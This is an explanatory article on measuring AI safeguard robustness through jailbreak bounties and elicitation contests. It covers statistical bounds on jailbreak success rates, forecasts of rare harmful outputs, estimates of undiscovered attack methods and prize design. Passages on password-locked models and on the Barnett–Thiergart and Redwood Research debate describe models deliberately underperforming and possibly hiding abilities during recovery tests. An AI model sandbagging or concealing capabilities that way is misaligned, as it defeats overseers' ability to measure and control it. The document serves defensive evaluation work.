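When a contest produces a few successes, a Poisson interval can bound the success rate. Its lower end is the expected count at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many successes as were observed, and its upper end is the expected count at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing no more than were observed. For two successes, the interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by the 226,000 queries that participants sent to Anthropic's exchange classifier gives 1.1 to 32 successes per million queries. The table applies this method to all four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared, counting each high-risk vulnerability as a success.

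| System | Successes | Queries | Successes per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals overlap. The exchange classifier has less than half the discovery rate of the system it replaced, but the same upper limit, because participants tested it much less. If the production system's true rate is 5 per million, it would take about 1.6 million queries, eight times as many as participants sent, to bring its upper limit below 10, the bottom of the last-generation interval.

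Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat successes as independent. If successes come in pairs, there are half as many independent events as successes, and the interval should be about 1.4 times as wide.

### Scaling to an adversary

A rate per hour becomes a forecast once the evaluator decides how long an attacker would work and how skilled they would be. If the attacker works H hours and succeeds s times as often per hour as the contestants, the expected number of successes is λHs, and the chance of at least one is

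1 − e^(−λHs).

Using the upper limit from Anthropic's first bounty, the results are:

| Attacker's hours | A tenth as effective (s = 0.1) | As effective (s = 1) | Ten times as effective (s = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 6% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 47% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 47% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

Only the product of hours and skill matters, so a tenfold error in either has the same effect. An evaluator can usually defend a range for the hours. For example, ten people working full time for three months put in about 5,000 hours. The skill factor is much harder to defend because nobody has measured how often real attackers succeed. The result also depends on whether the evaluator uses the central rate or the upper limit. With 1,000 hours and equal skill, the central rate gives a 14% chance of success and the upper limit gives 47%.

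Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a more detailed version. Their imaginary developer pays a red team, a group of people who attack the system on purpose, to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each person fulfils as the hours go by, then extrapolates these curves to estimate E(r), the time it takes to get around the safeguards for r requests. Someone who makes Q requests a day would need r/Q days with an unguarded model. With the safeguards in place, they reach the same point after

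r/Q + E(r)

days. The last step is to ask how many attackers would keep going for that long.

Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can get two a day, so the attack would take 30 days without safeguards and 80 days with safeguards that add 50. If 40% of attackers would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 80, the safeguards stop seven out of eight of those who would otherwise have finished. The total would be 130 days if attackers took twice as long as the red team to get around the safeguards, and 55 days if they took half as long.

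Clymer and colleagues avoid guessing a skill factor by choosing a weak adversary. Their attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The red team must be more competent on average, have at least as many resources, and be well paid for success, so its results should overstate what a novice could do. That argument doesn't work for a group of professionals, who may be better than the red team. Clymer and colleagues also describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think extrapolation is difficult enough that developers should keep testing after release, for example through a bounty, instead of relying on one forecast.

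### Extrapolating a curve

Contests that produce scores give the evaluator more to work with. The usual approach is to fit

score = a + b log₁₀(effort)

and read off the score at a higher level of effort. Suppose a model scores 20%, 30% and 40% after 1, 10 and 100 hours of elicitation. The fitted line predicts 60% at 10,000 hours. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the 95% interval for the line at that point is about 47% to 73%. It is that wide because the forecast reaches as far beyond the data as the data extend. The interval also assumes that the line stays straight, which it cannot do forever, since this one passes 100% at a hundred million hours.

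The bigger danger is that performance can change suddenly at a threshold. Suppose an AI system must complete all 20 steps of an attack for it to succeed. If the chance of completing each step rises from 70% to 80% to 90% as effort grows, the chance of completing the attack rises from 0.08% to 1.2% to 12%. Ten attempts at either of the lower levels would most likely all fail, and a curve fitted to those results would predict failure at any level of effort. A curve fitted to the number of steps completed would give some warning that the attack could succeed with more effort.

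In a real example from software testing, Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, tried to predict how much of a widely used image library's code a fuzzer would reach. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs into other software to make it crash. After one minute, the forecast for ten minutes was 71.5%, and the fuzzer reached 70.5%. After ten minutes, the forecast for fifteen was 71.7%, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%. The second forecast missed by nearly 12 points even though it extended to only one and a half times the running time so far, compared with ten times for the first. It missed because the fuzzer, which adapts its inputs to what it has already found, had suddenly reached new parts of the program.

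Böhme used a different formula from the one above, but any smooth curve would have fit that jump poorly. The same goes for the jumps that new scaffolds and jailbreak methods cause in AI contests.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

AI models choose their words partly at random, so a jailbreak prompt that is refused on one try might still get an answer once in every thousand. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small models without a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions when asked each one once, but answered 74% of them at least once when asked each one 10,000 times.

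Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast larger ones. For each prompt they estimate p, the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts scoring above ψ decreases linearly as ψ rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to find the score that only one prompt in n would exceed. Along this line, −ln p for the most dangerous prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

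For example, suppose the best prompt in a hundred works once in a million tries, and the best in a thousand works once in 10,000. If p is the probability that a prompt works, the values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by about two-thirds. The next two values are 6.1 and 4.1, which means the best prompt in 10,000 should work about 0.2% of the time, and the best in 100,000 about 1.7%. An evaluator who had seen only a thousand failed prompts could use this to estimate how many more an attacker would need.

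Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across all their settings for that test. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways a model could give the same information. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated sampling to catch more of them. In that test, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

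Measuring a rare behaviour by repeated sampling takes many samples, and Angell and colleagues found a way to use fewer. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, then sample answers from that copy. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighting corrects for the extra misbehaviour, and the estimates match those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, so a developer could apply it to failed bounty entries but outside contestants usually could not.

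These forecasts apply to more prompts of the same kind from people who don't adapt to what they see, whereas contestants adapt, and small changes to a prompt matter. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times without trying to create a jailbreak. One rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. They could still predict the worst case among rewordings they had set aside, but they had chosen which ones to set aside at random, and a determined attacker's prompts are not a random sample from a test set.

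Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, argue that a probability of failure exists only for a stated distribution of prompts, and that red teaming finds failures without specifying a distribution. They define an artificial distribution and work towards its extremes in stages. If three rounds each keep the most severe 10% of prompts, and 20 of the 100 prompts in the final batch reach the target, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They applied this method to excessively long and repetitive answers from 12 models, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of distribution. They describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, which is also the safest way to read an extreme-value forecast based on contest entries.

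### Estimating how many methods nobody has found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a rainforest and need to estimate how many species they missed. They base the estimate on the rare species they did find. If many species turned up only once, there are probably many others that didn't turn up at all.

Let n be the number of individuals in the sample, f₁ the number of species seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next individual belongs to a new species is

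f₁/n.

An estimator called Chao1 puts the number of unseen species at about

f₁²/(2f₂).

Böhme applied both estimators to fuzzing by treating each input as an individual and each path through the program as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had followed 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the chance was below 1 in a million. By then the fuzzer had followed 95 paths once and 42 twice, which implies about 107 still to find and a total of roughly 5,200. By the end of the week it had found 5,392, nearly 200 more than the estimated total. Böhme notes that ecologists usually advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample, and the full week was seven times as long as the period used for the estimate.

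In an AI bounty, each method of attack would count as a species. Suppose a bounty receives 40 successful reports that use 12 different methods, 6 of which appear once and 3 twice. The chance that the next success uses a new method is 6/40, or 15%, and about 6 methods remain undiscovered.

Good-Turing estimation can still work when no attempt has succeeded, if the evaluator sorts the failures. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that when a fuzzer has found no errors, the estimated chance that the next input will reveal a new species is an upper limit on the chance that it will expose an error, because any undiscovered error would be a new species. An AI developer could similarly sort failed attempts by method and by how the model responded.

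The result depends on how finely the developer sorts jailbreaks into methods. A fuzzer labels every path automatically, but somebody has to decide whether two jailbreaks use the same method. If a reviewer in the 40-report example merged some of the methods, leaving 2 that appear once and 3 that appear twice, the estimated chance that the next success uses a new method would fall from 15% to 5%, and the estimated number of methods still to find would fall from 6 to less than 1.

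Bounty rules can also bias the estimates. If only the first report of a method earns money, people have little reason to submit duplicates, so nearly every method will appear only once. The estimators will then produce a vast number of undiscovered methods because of the payment rule. They also assume that each attempt is an independent draw, while contestants learn from what they and others have tried. Böhme's fuzzer also adapts, and the estimates were still fairly accurate in tests of six programs, but contestants can change their approach more suddenly, for example after reading about a new technique.

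### Adjusting for the size of the prize

The most direct correction for a small prize is to multiply effort by

(new prize / old prize)^ε,

where ε is the elasticity. Bug bounty records and the experiments on pay suggest values from about 0.1 to 7, depending on what people were looking for. The table applies the formula to a contest that had a 20% chance of finding a dangerous capability if it existed. The last two columns show what would have happened with a prize ten times as large, for an evaluator who starts at a 50% probability of danger.

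| Elasticity | Effort if the prize doubles | Effort if the prize grows tenfold | Chance of finding the capability | Probability of danger after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.07 | × 1.26 | 25% | 43% |
| 0.2 | × 1.15 | × 1.58 | 30% | 41% |
| 1 | × 2 | × 10 | 89% | 10% |
| 2 | × 4 | × 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
| 7 | × 128 | × 10 million | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

An evaluator could justify almost any conclusion by choosing the elasticity of hours worked with respect to prize size. At 0.1, the larger prize would hardly have mattered, while at 2, a null result would have been close to proof of safety. Applied to the 4,720 hours in Anthropic's first bounty, an elasticity of 7 implies that a tenfold prize would draw 47 billion hours of work, or about six hours from every person alive.

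Part of the problem is that the 7 comes from Wang and colleagues' estimate of 7.24, which is a ratio of percentage changes, not an exponent. Raising the payment tenfold is a 900% increase, so by their definition it would bring in 66 times as many bugs. Using 7.24 as an exponent implies 17 million times as many. Even by their definition, the 95% interval of 2.20 to 32.44 allows anything from 21 to 293 times as many. These elasticities also measure how discoveries respond to payment, not how effort responds.

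The elasticity that Wang and colleagues found would probably have been lower if every company had raised its rewards at once. Among large bounty programmes, only Google's raised its rewards during the period they studied, so Google became more attractive than its rivals.

An elasticity measured on similar AI systems with similar participants would narrow the range, though perhaps not by enough. If an organiser knew the elasticity was between 0.4 and 0.8, a prize ten times as large would multiply effort by between 2.5 and 6.3. In the example above, a null result would then leave the probability of danger between 20% and 36%. For a prize twice as large, the range would be 40% to 43%, so small extrapolations are much less uncertain.

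An evaluator who has measured the contestants' hours doesn't need to adjust for prize size as well to interpret the result. The hours already reflect whatever effect the prize had on how long people worked, so correcting for both would count that effect twice. The elasticity of effort, meaning how strongly hours respond to prize size, is useful for predicting how long contestants would have worked for a different prize, or for roughly estimating their hours when nobody recorded them.

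### When hours are not equal

Most of these methods treat all hours, queries or attempts as interchangeable, which is wrong partly because people need time to learn how a system behaves. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty worked about 26 hours on average. If nobody can succeed in their first 20 hours, and everyone worked for the average time, only about 1,060 of the 4,720 hours count. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of one success per 350 of those later hours. Under these assumptions, someone who works for only ten hours has no chance of success, while a single attacker who works for 1,000 hours has up to a 94% chance, compared with 47% under the simple calculation.

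Differences in skill cause the same problem. If only the best 5% of participants could have found a jailbreak, and they worked as long as everyone else, the relevant effort was 236 hours. The upper limit on the success rate for an attacker of their ability is then one success per 79 hours.

Systems can rank differently depending on whether effort is measured in queries or hours. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system had almost the same discovery rate per query, but successful attackers reported needing less time on average for the two-stage system (33 hours). The production system had the lowest discovery rate per query, yet its one vulnerability took only 30 hours to find.

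Recording each participant's effort separately lets an evaluator check whether success becomes more likely with experience, or apply the rule of three only to people whose skill and persistence resemble the attacker's. The second approach leaves a much smaller sample, so the upper limit on the success rate will be higher, but it will apply to people like the attacker.

### When contests overstate the risk

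The corrections so far mostly adjust for contestants who put in too little effort. A contest can also make an attack look easier than it would be in practice, in which case the skill factor s should be below 1.

Feedback from a grader is one reason a contest can be easier than a real attack. A contestant with 20 possible answers who can submit one every five minutes will find the right one within 100 minutes. If a real attacker had to test each answer in a laboratory for two days, the same search could take up to 40 days. Clymer and colleagues compare three ways of running the grading. Penalising wrong submissions heavily is the most realistic, because a real attacker loses time on each mistake. Allowing submissions without penalty but at a limited rate makes the contestant's job easier. Telling contestants the correct answer in advance makes it easier still, but removes the advantage of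 any who already know it.

Graders can also reward answers that would be little use to an attacker. In Anthropic's first bounty, many participants replaced the dangerous terms in a question with vague or harmless ones and collected general laboratory advice that happened to contain the right keywords. Others asked for very long answers, which matched more of the marking scheme simply because they contained more text. Sharma and colleagues describe one answer that didn't mention the toxin in question or the plant it comes from but still scored 8 out of 12, compared with 10 for an unguarded model's answer.

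Partial successes can overstate an attacker's chance of completing every step. The best participant in that bounty got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker needed a detailed answer at each of ten steps and had an independent 60% chance each time, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. The true chance could be much higher, because real steps are not independent and an attacker may be able to fill some gaps from other sources, but it is unlikely to be near 60%.

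Contest rules often remove obstacles that an attacker would face. For example, participants may be allowed to answer the easiest questions first, or to keep an account that the developer would normally ban. Clymer and colleagues suggest letting them continue after such a ban but adding the time it would take to get a new account, which a separate team can estimate. They also point out that a developer may fix a flaw within a day of discovering it. A contestant who finds a universal jailbreak can use it on every question within hours, while someone working on a weapon for months might get only a few answers before the jailbreak stops working.

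## Designing contests and wording the claims they support

The corrections for limited effort depend on how strongly contestants respond to money, how hard they worked and what they were likely to miss. Evaluators usually have to guess these things afterwards, but an organiser who plans ahead can measure them.

### Randomising the prize

The most direct way to measure the effect of prize size is to run several contests on the same or equivalent tasks and assign each contest's prize at random. Each person should be allowed to enter only one contest, because otherwise people would move to the best-paid one. TopCoder's practice of having separate groups work on the same problem at the same time would suit this design. An organiser could recruit 150 people and divide them into ten groups of 15, with a $5,000 prize in each of five groups and a $50,000 prize in each of the other five.

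By the earlier calculation, comparing best scores might take about 120 contests at each prize, but comparing hours worked would take far fewer. Suppose the natural logarithm of hours worked has a standard deviation of 1, so that someone one standard deviation above the typical entrant works 2.7 times as long as the typical entrant. If the tenfold prize multiplies hours by 1.58, the same sample-size formula gives about 74 people at each prize. Ten groups would be just enough, and the prizes would cost $275,000 instead of $6.6 million. In practice the organiser would need somewhat more people, because members of a group affect each other's effort.

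This design doesn't measure how prize size affects who enters, because the recruits have already agreed to take part. To measure that, the organiser could randomly split a list of qualified people in two, invite each half with a different prize, and compare who accepts. Some people will resent a smaller offer if they hear about the larger one. Telling everyone that prizes are assigned at random might help.

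### Raising a bounty in steps

An organiser can also start with a low bounty and raise it on announced dates until someone succeeds. If nobody claims the bounty at $10,000, $20,000 or $40,000 but somebody claims it at $80,000, the evaluator learns roughly how much it costs to get someone to break the system.

The obvious problem is that a person with a working attack may wait for a higher price. Suppose each step multiplies the reward by g, and r is the chance that a rival claims it before the next step. Waiting pays if

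(1 − r)g > 1.

If the reward doubles at each step, waiting increases the expected reward whenever r is below 1 in 2, but with steps of 20%, it does so only when r is below 1 in 6. However, at one step every two weeks, raising the reward from $10,000 to $160,000 takes 32 weeks in steps of 20%, compared with 8 weeks by doubling.

A developer that logs every query could instead pay the reward that applied on the day the attack first worked. That removes the gain from withholding a finished attack, although people could still delay searching for one.

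If the prize rises during a contest, its size when somebody succeeds also depends on how much time has passed, because participants learn and their tools improve. Anthropic had this problem in its 2025 demo, when it added a prize on the third day. An organiser with several comparable bounties could choose the dates of the increases at random and check whether effort rises after each increase.

### Paying for work that fails

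A bounty on a secure system costs its sponsor very little, because participants who fail are not paid for their work. With a fixed retainer, the sponsor pays for some of that work whether or not they succeed.

In the earlier example of a bounty as a search, a participant who valued an hour at $100 gave up on a $15,000 bounty after about 35 hours. If the organiser also pays $60 an hour, each hour costs the participant $40, so the participant quits when the chance of success in the next hour falls below 1 in 375 instead of 1 in 150. This extends the search to about 93 hours and raises the chance of finding an existing flaw from 50% to 85%. If the participant finds nothing, the probability that the flaw exists is then 13% instead of 33%.

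A bounty of $37,500 without a retainer would have the same effect on this participant. For a single expert, the retainer is cheaper. It costs at most about $5,600, while the extra $22,500 of bounty would be due about 42% of the time, for an average cost of about $9,600. For 20 people, the retainers could cost $112,000 and the larger bounty would be cheaper, though each person would have less reason to work when competing against 19 others. Retainers therefore suit a few carefully chosen experts better than an open crowd.

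People on a retainer may log hours without trying hard, so the organiser should keep a substantial prize as well. The organiser can also make payment depend on a record of the methods tried, the queries sent and the money spent on computing. Organisers often know little about the people who fail, even though a null result is based entirely on their attempts.

Organizers should record why each person stopped. Someone who left for better-paid work might have continued for a larger prize, while someone who ran out of ideas might not have got much further. It also helps to ask participants at the start how likely they think they are to succeed. If most of them say 1%, their pessimism may explain a null result better than the prize size does.

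### Hiding a capability to see who finds it

Unlike these designs, a recovery test directly measures q₁, the chance that contestants find a capability or flaw that exists. The organiser hides something in a model and counts how often people find it.

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced a version of this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability without the password. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats the study as a template for testing elicitation methods. An evaluator builds models that underperform in several ways, applies the method to each, and checks whether the method predicts what the models can do once unlocked.

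The same approach could test the contestants. Suppose an organiser plants ten separate weaknesses in a copy of a system, and a crowd finds seven. The estimate of q₁ is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 93%. If a similar crowd working equally hard then found nothing in the real system, a 50% probability of danger would fall to 23%, or to between 6% and 39% across that interval. Even if the first crowd had found 20 out of 20 planted weaknesses, the lower end of the interval for q₁ would be 83%, so the probability of danger after a null result could still be 14%.

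An organiser could combine this with randomised prizes to see how q₁ changes with the reward. It would take about 290 independently planted flaws at each prize to detect a rise in q₁ from 20% to 30%, but fewer than ten to detect a rise from 20% to 89%. A tenfold increase in the prize would produce these rises at effort elasticities of 0.2 and 1, respectively. An affordable recovery test could therefore detect a large effect of prize size but not a small one.

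The main weakness of planted flaws is that they may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A contestant with only a chat window could not guess a long random password, so failing to unlock a model protected by one would reveal almost nothing about their skill. A more realistic test would hide an ability behind something a real attacker might overlook, such as an unusual tool or a long run. Contestants who had not read about the later results could also work on an older model whose abilities evaluators at first underestimated.

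Redwood Research points out further limits. A model that underperforms of its own accord may do so by a different mechanism from one that developers trained to underperform, though this is less of a worry if the method works on models that underperform in many different ways. Such a model might also hide its abilities during the recovery test. Evaluators can plant only abilities they already know how to bring out, so they can't build a recovery test for any others.

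### Whether testing can establish an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the model's best performance. A model might also learn a missing skill during a task, from material in its prompt. If a model fails at three of the ten skills an attack requires, separate tests of those skills would suggest that it cannot carry out the attack, but it might learn all three from documents an attacker supplies.

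Redwood Research replies that an evaluator assessing misuse needs to know only what a particular kind of attacker could achieve. If the testers are more capable than that attacker, their best result sets an upper limit on the attacker's. Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The team probably outnumbers all such terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. New elicitation techniques don't necessarily undermine the comparison, since the team can read the same published research and repeat the test. In a month, 100 contractors would work about 16,000 hours, more than three times the estimated total for Anthropic's first jailbreak bounty.

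Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle for misuse. Testers may be able to train the model specifically for the dangerous task or use a version without safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do. But they think current evaluations very probably miss important threats or draw out too little of the model's ability. Testers lose these advantages if attackers steal the model's weights (its parameters) or the developer publishes them. Outsiders also can't easily judge whether they have matched an intelligence agency's abilities, because those are classified.

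The two sides mostly disagree about whether developers can meet the conditions, at least for human attackers. They disagree more about a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester drew out. Training can correct deliberate underperformance if somebody can demonstrate or recognise good performance. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can provide examples of attacks that humans have not invented. Redwood Research concedes that this is a problem for tasks at which models far exceed people. It suggests having people direct the model to try particular strategies during training, although those people might not think of the best ones.

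Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting most capabilities than Google puts into testing them. It makes an exception for AI research, where Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does, so its own rate of progress is evidence of what its models can do. That argument is good while AI research remains commercially valuable to Google, but it doesn't apply to biological weapons, which Google has no commercial reason to develop.

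Redwood Research relies on advantages that prize contests usually lack. Contestants tend to get the public product with its safeguards, can't retrain it, and may be less skilled than the attackers they represent. A null result can bound what similar people would achieve with similar access and effort, which is a much weaker claim than a ceiling on the model's capabilities. An organiser who wants to claim more could give a few vetted experts a model without safeguards on a secure computer.

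### What current rules require

None of the main rules and guidelines sets a minimum prize or token budget. The most detailed, the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Elicitation must match both the abilities of likely misusers and the tools and scaffolds developers expect the model to have in ordinary use. Testers need enough computing power for long runs and repeats, engineers who can fix bugs that lower scores, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

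The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. The HAWK attack took only 60 hours, but an evaluation team without $100,000 for computing might still have missed it. The Code also requires independent outside testers, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified. The Commission could enforce the underlying EU rules only from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

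Companies' own policies are less exact. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds provisions on elicitation in 7 of 12 policies. Anthropic's 2023 policy included using 1% of compute for elicitation. In 2024 Anthropic replaced that with a requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers, because it had found that specific methods go out of date. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate risks but sets no particular standard for elicitation.

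That policy does set a goal for Anthropic's internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. A recovery test would be a fair way to check this, since both groups could search for the same planted flaws.

Google commits only to "seek to apply appropriate" scaffolds and computing. OpenAI puts more weight on how it interprets the result. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes taking a cautious approach when OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, as it later did with Astra.

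The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, recommends that testers base their effort on what likely attackers would invest, given their resources and alternatives. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) advises testers to use models that rarely refuse, and either to leave a margin for better techniques or to treat results as valid for a limited time. Developers may be able to use earlier tests to estimate the gains from elicitation if a model is only slightly better than its predecessor, but they need new experiments if the improvement is larger.

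It is hard to check whether developers follow any of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that every report it examined needed to describe elicitation conditions better. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman writes that Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on an AI research test. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Readers can't interpret either figure without knowing the number of attempts.

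### The costs of larger prizes

A larger prize may lead more people to acquire dangerous methods. If five people find the same jailbreak and only the first gets paid, the other four have a working attack and no payment for it. Non-disclosure agreements help, but paying a smaller amount to everyone who reports the method would give them less reason to sell it. Capability contests carry a similar risk if the rules require winners to publish their code, because a good hacking agent is as useful to criminals as to evaluators. And if the organiser gives contestants an unguarded model, more people can misuse or steal it.

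Larger prizes can also cause false alarms. Suppose each worthless submission has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling the grader. With 100 such submissions, the chance of accepting at least one is about 10%. If a bigger prize attracts 2,000, the chance rises to 86%, and the developer might delay a release or add safeguards unnecessarily. Having a second team reproduce every apparent success would bring the chance back to about 10% if the team catches 19 out of 20 errors. An organiser should therefore increase its budget for checking along with the prize.

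A large enough reward might tempt an employee to pass details of a flaw to an outsider in return for a share. The bounty would then record a success that is weak evidence of what outsiders can find by themselves.

A large contest prize is easier to justify when the result could change a decision. A developer that already treats its model as dangerous in biology gains little from a $1 million contest to test that, and would do better to spend the money testing its safeguards. If a developer instead plans to release its model with fewer safeguards because nobody has shown it to be dangerous, a more thorough search for dangerous capabilities could prevent a serious mistake. Retainers for a few vetted experts may then be a better first step than a larger public prize, since they buy a known amount of work and spread the methods less widely.

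### Wording a null result

"Nobody could break the system" leaves readers to assume that capable people tried hard. A useful statement specifies the participants' effort and skill, the reward, the access they had, and the dates of testing. It also includes the type of attacker the conclusion applies to, the best partial result, and an expiry date for the claim. For a capability contest, the statement should report the best score separately from any estimate of the system's maximum capability.

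The example below is for a safeguard bounty, and all its figures are invented. The 12% comes from the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of one success per 800 hours.

> Between 5 and 30 October 2026, 60 people tried to find a single method that would get version 3 of the system to answer ten questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded, and the best method got answers to six. All 60 had previously broken the safeguards of a commercial AI model. Together they worked for an estimated 2,400 hours and sent 310,000 queries. The developer offered $50,000 for the first success and paid each participant $60 an hour for up to 60 hours. Participants used the public product and could not retrain the model or switch off its safeguards. In a separate test, a similar group working for about as long found 7 of 10 weaknesses that the developer had planted in a copy of the system. For a lone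 attacker with the same skill and access who works for 100 hours, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success is about 12%, assuming that successes occur at a steady rate. The result does not cover professional teams, attackers with better tools or anyone who has stolen the model's weights. It is not evidence that the underlying model lacks dangerous knowledge. The claim expires on 30 April 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the system or somebody publishes a substantially better method of attack.
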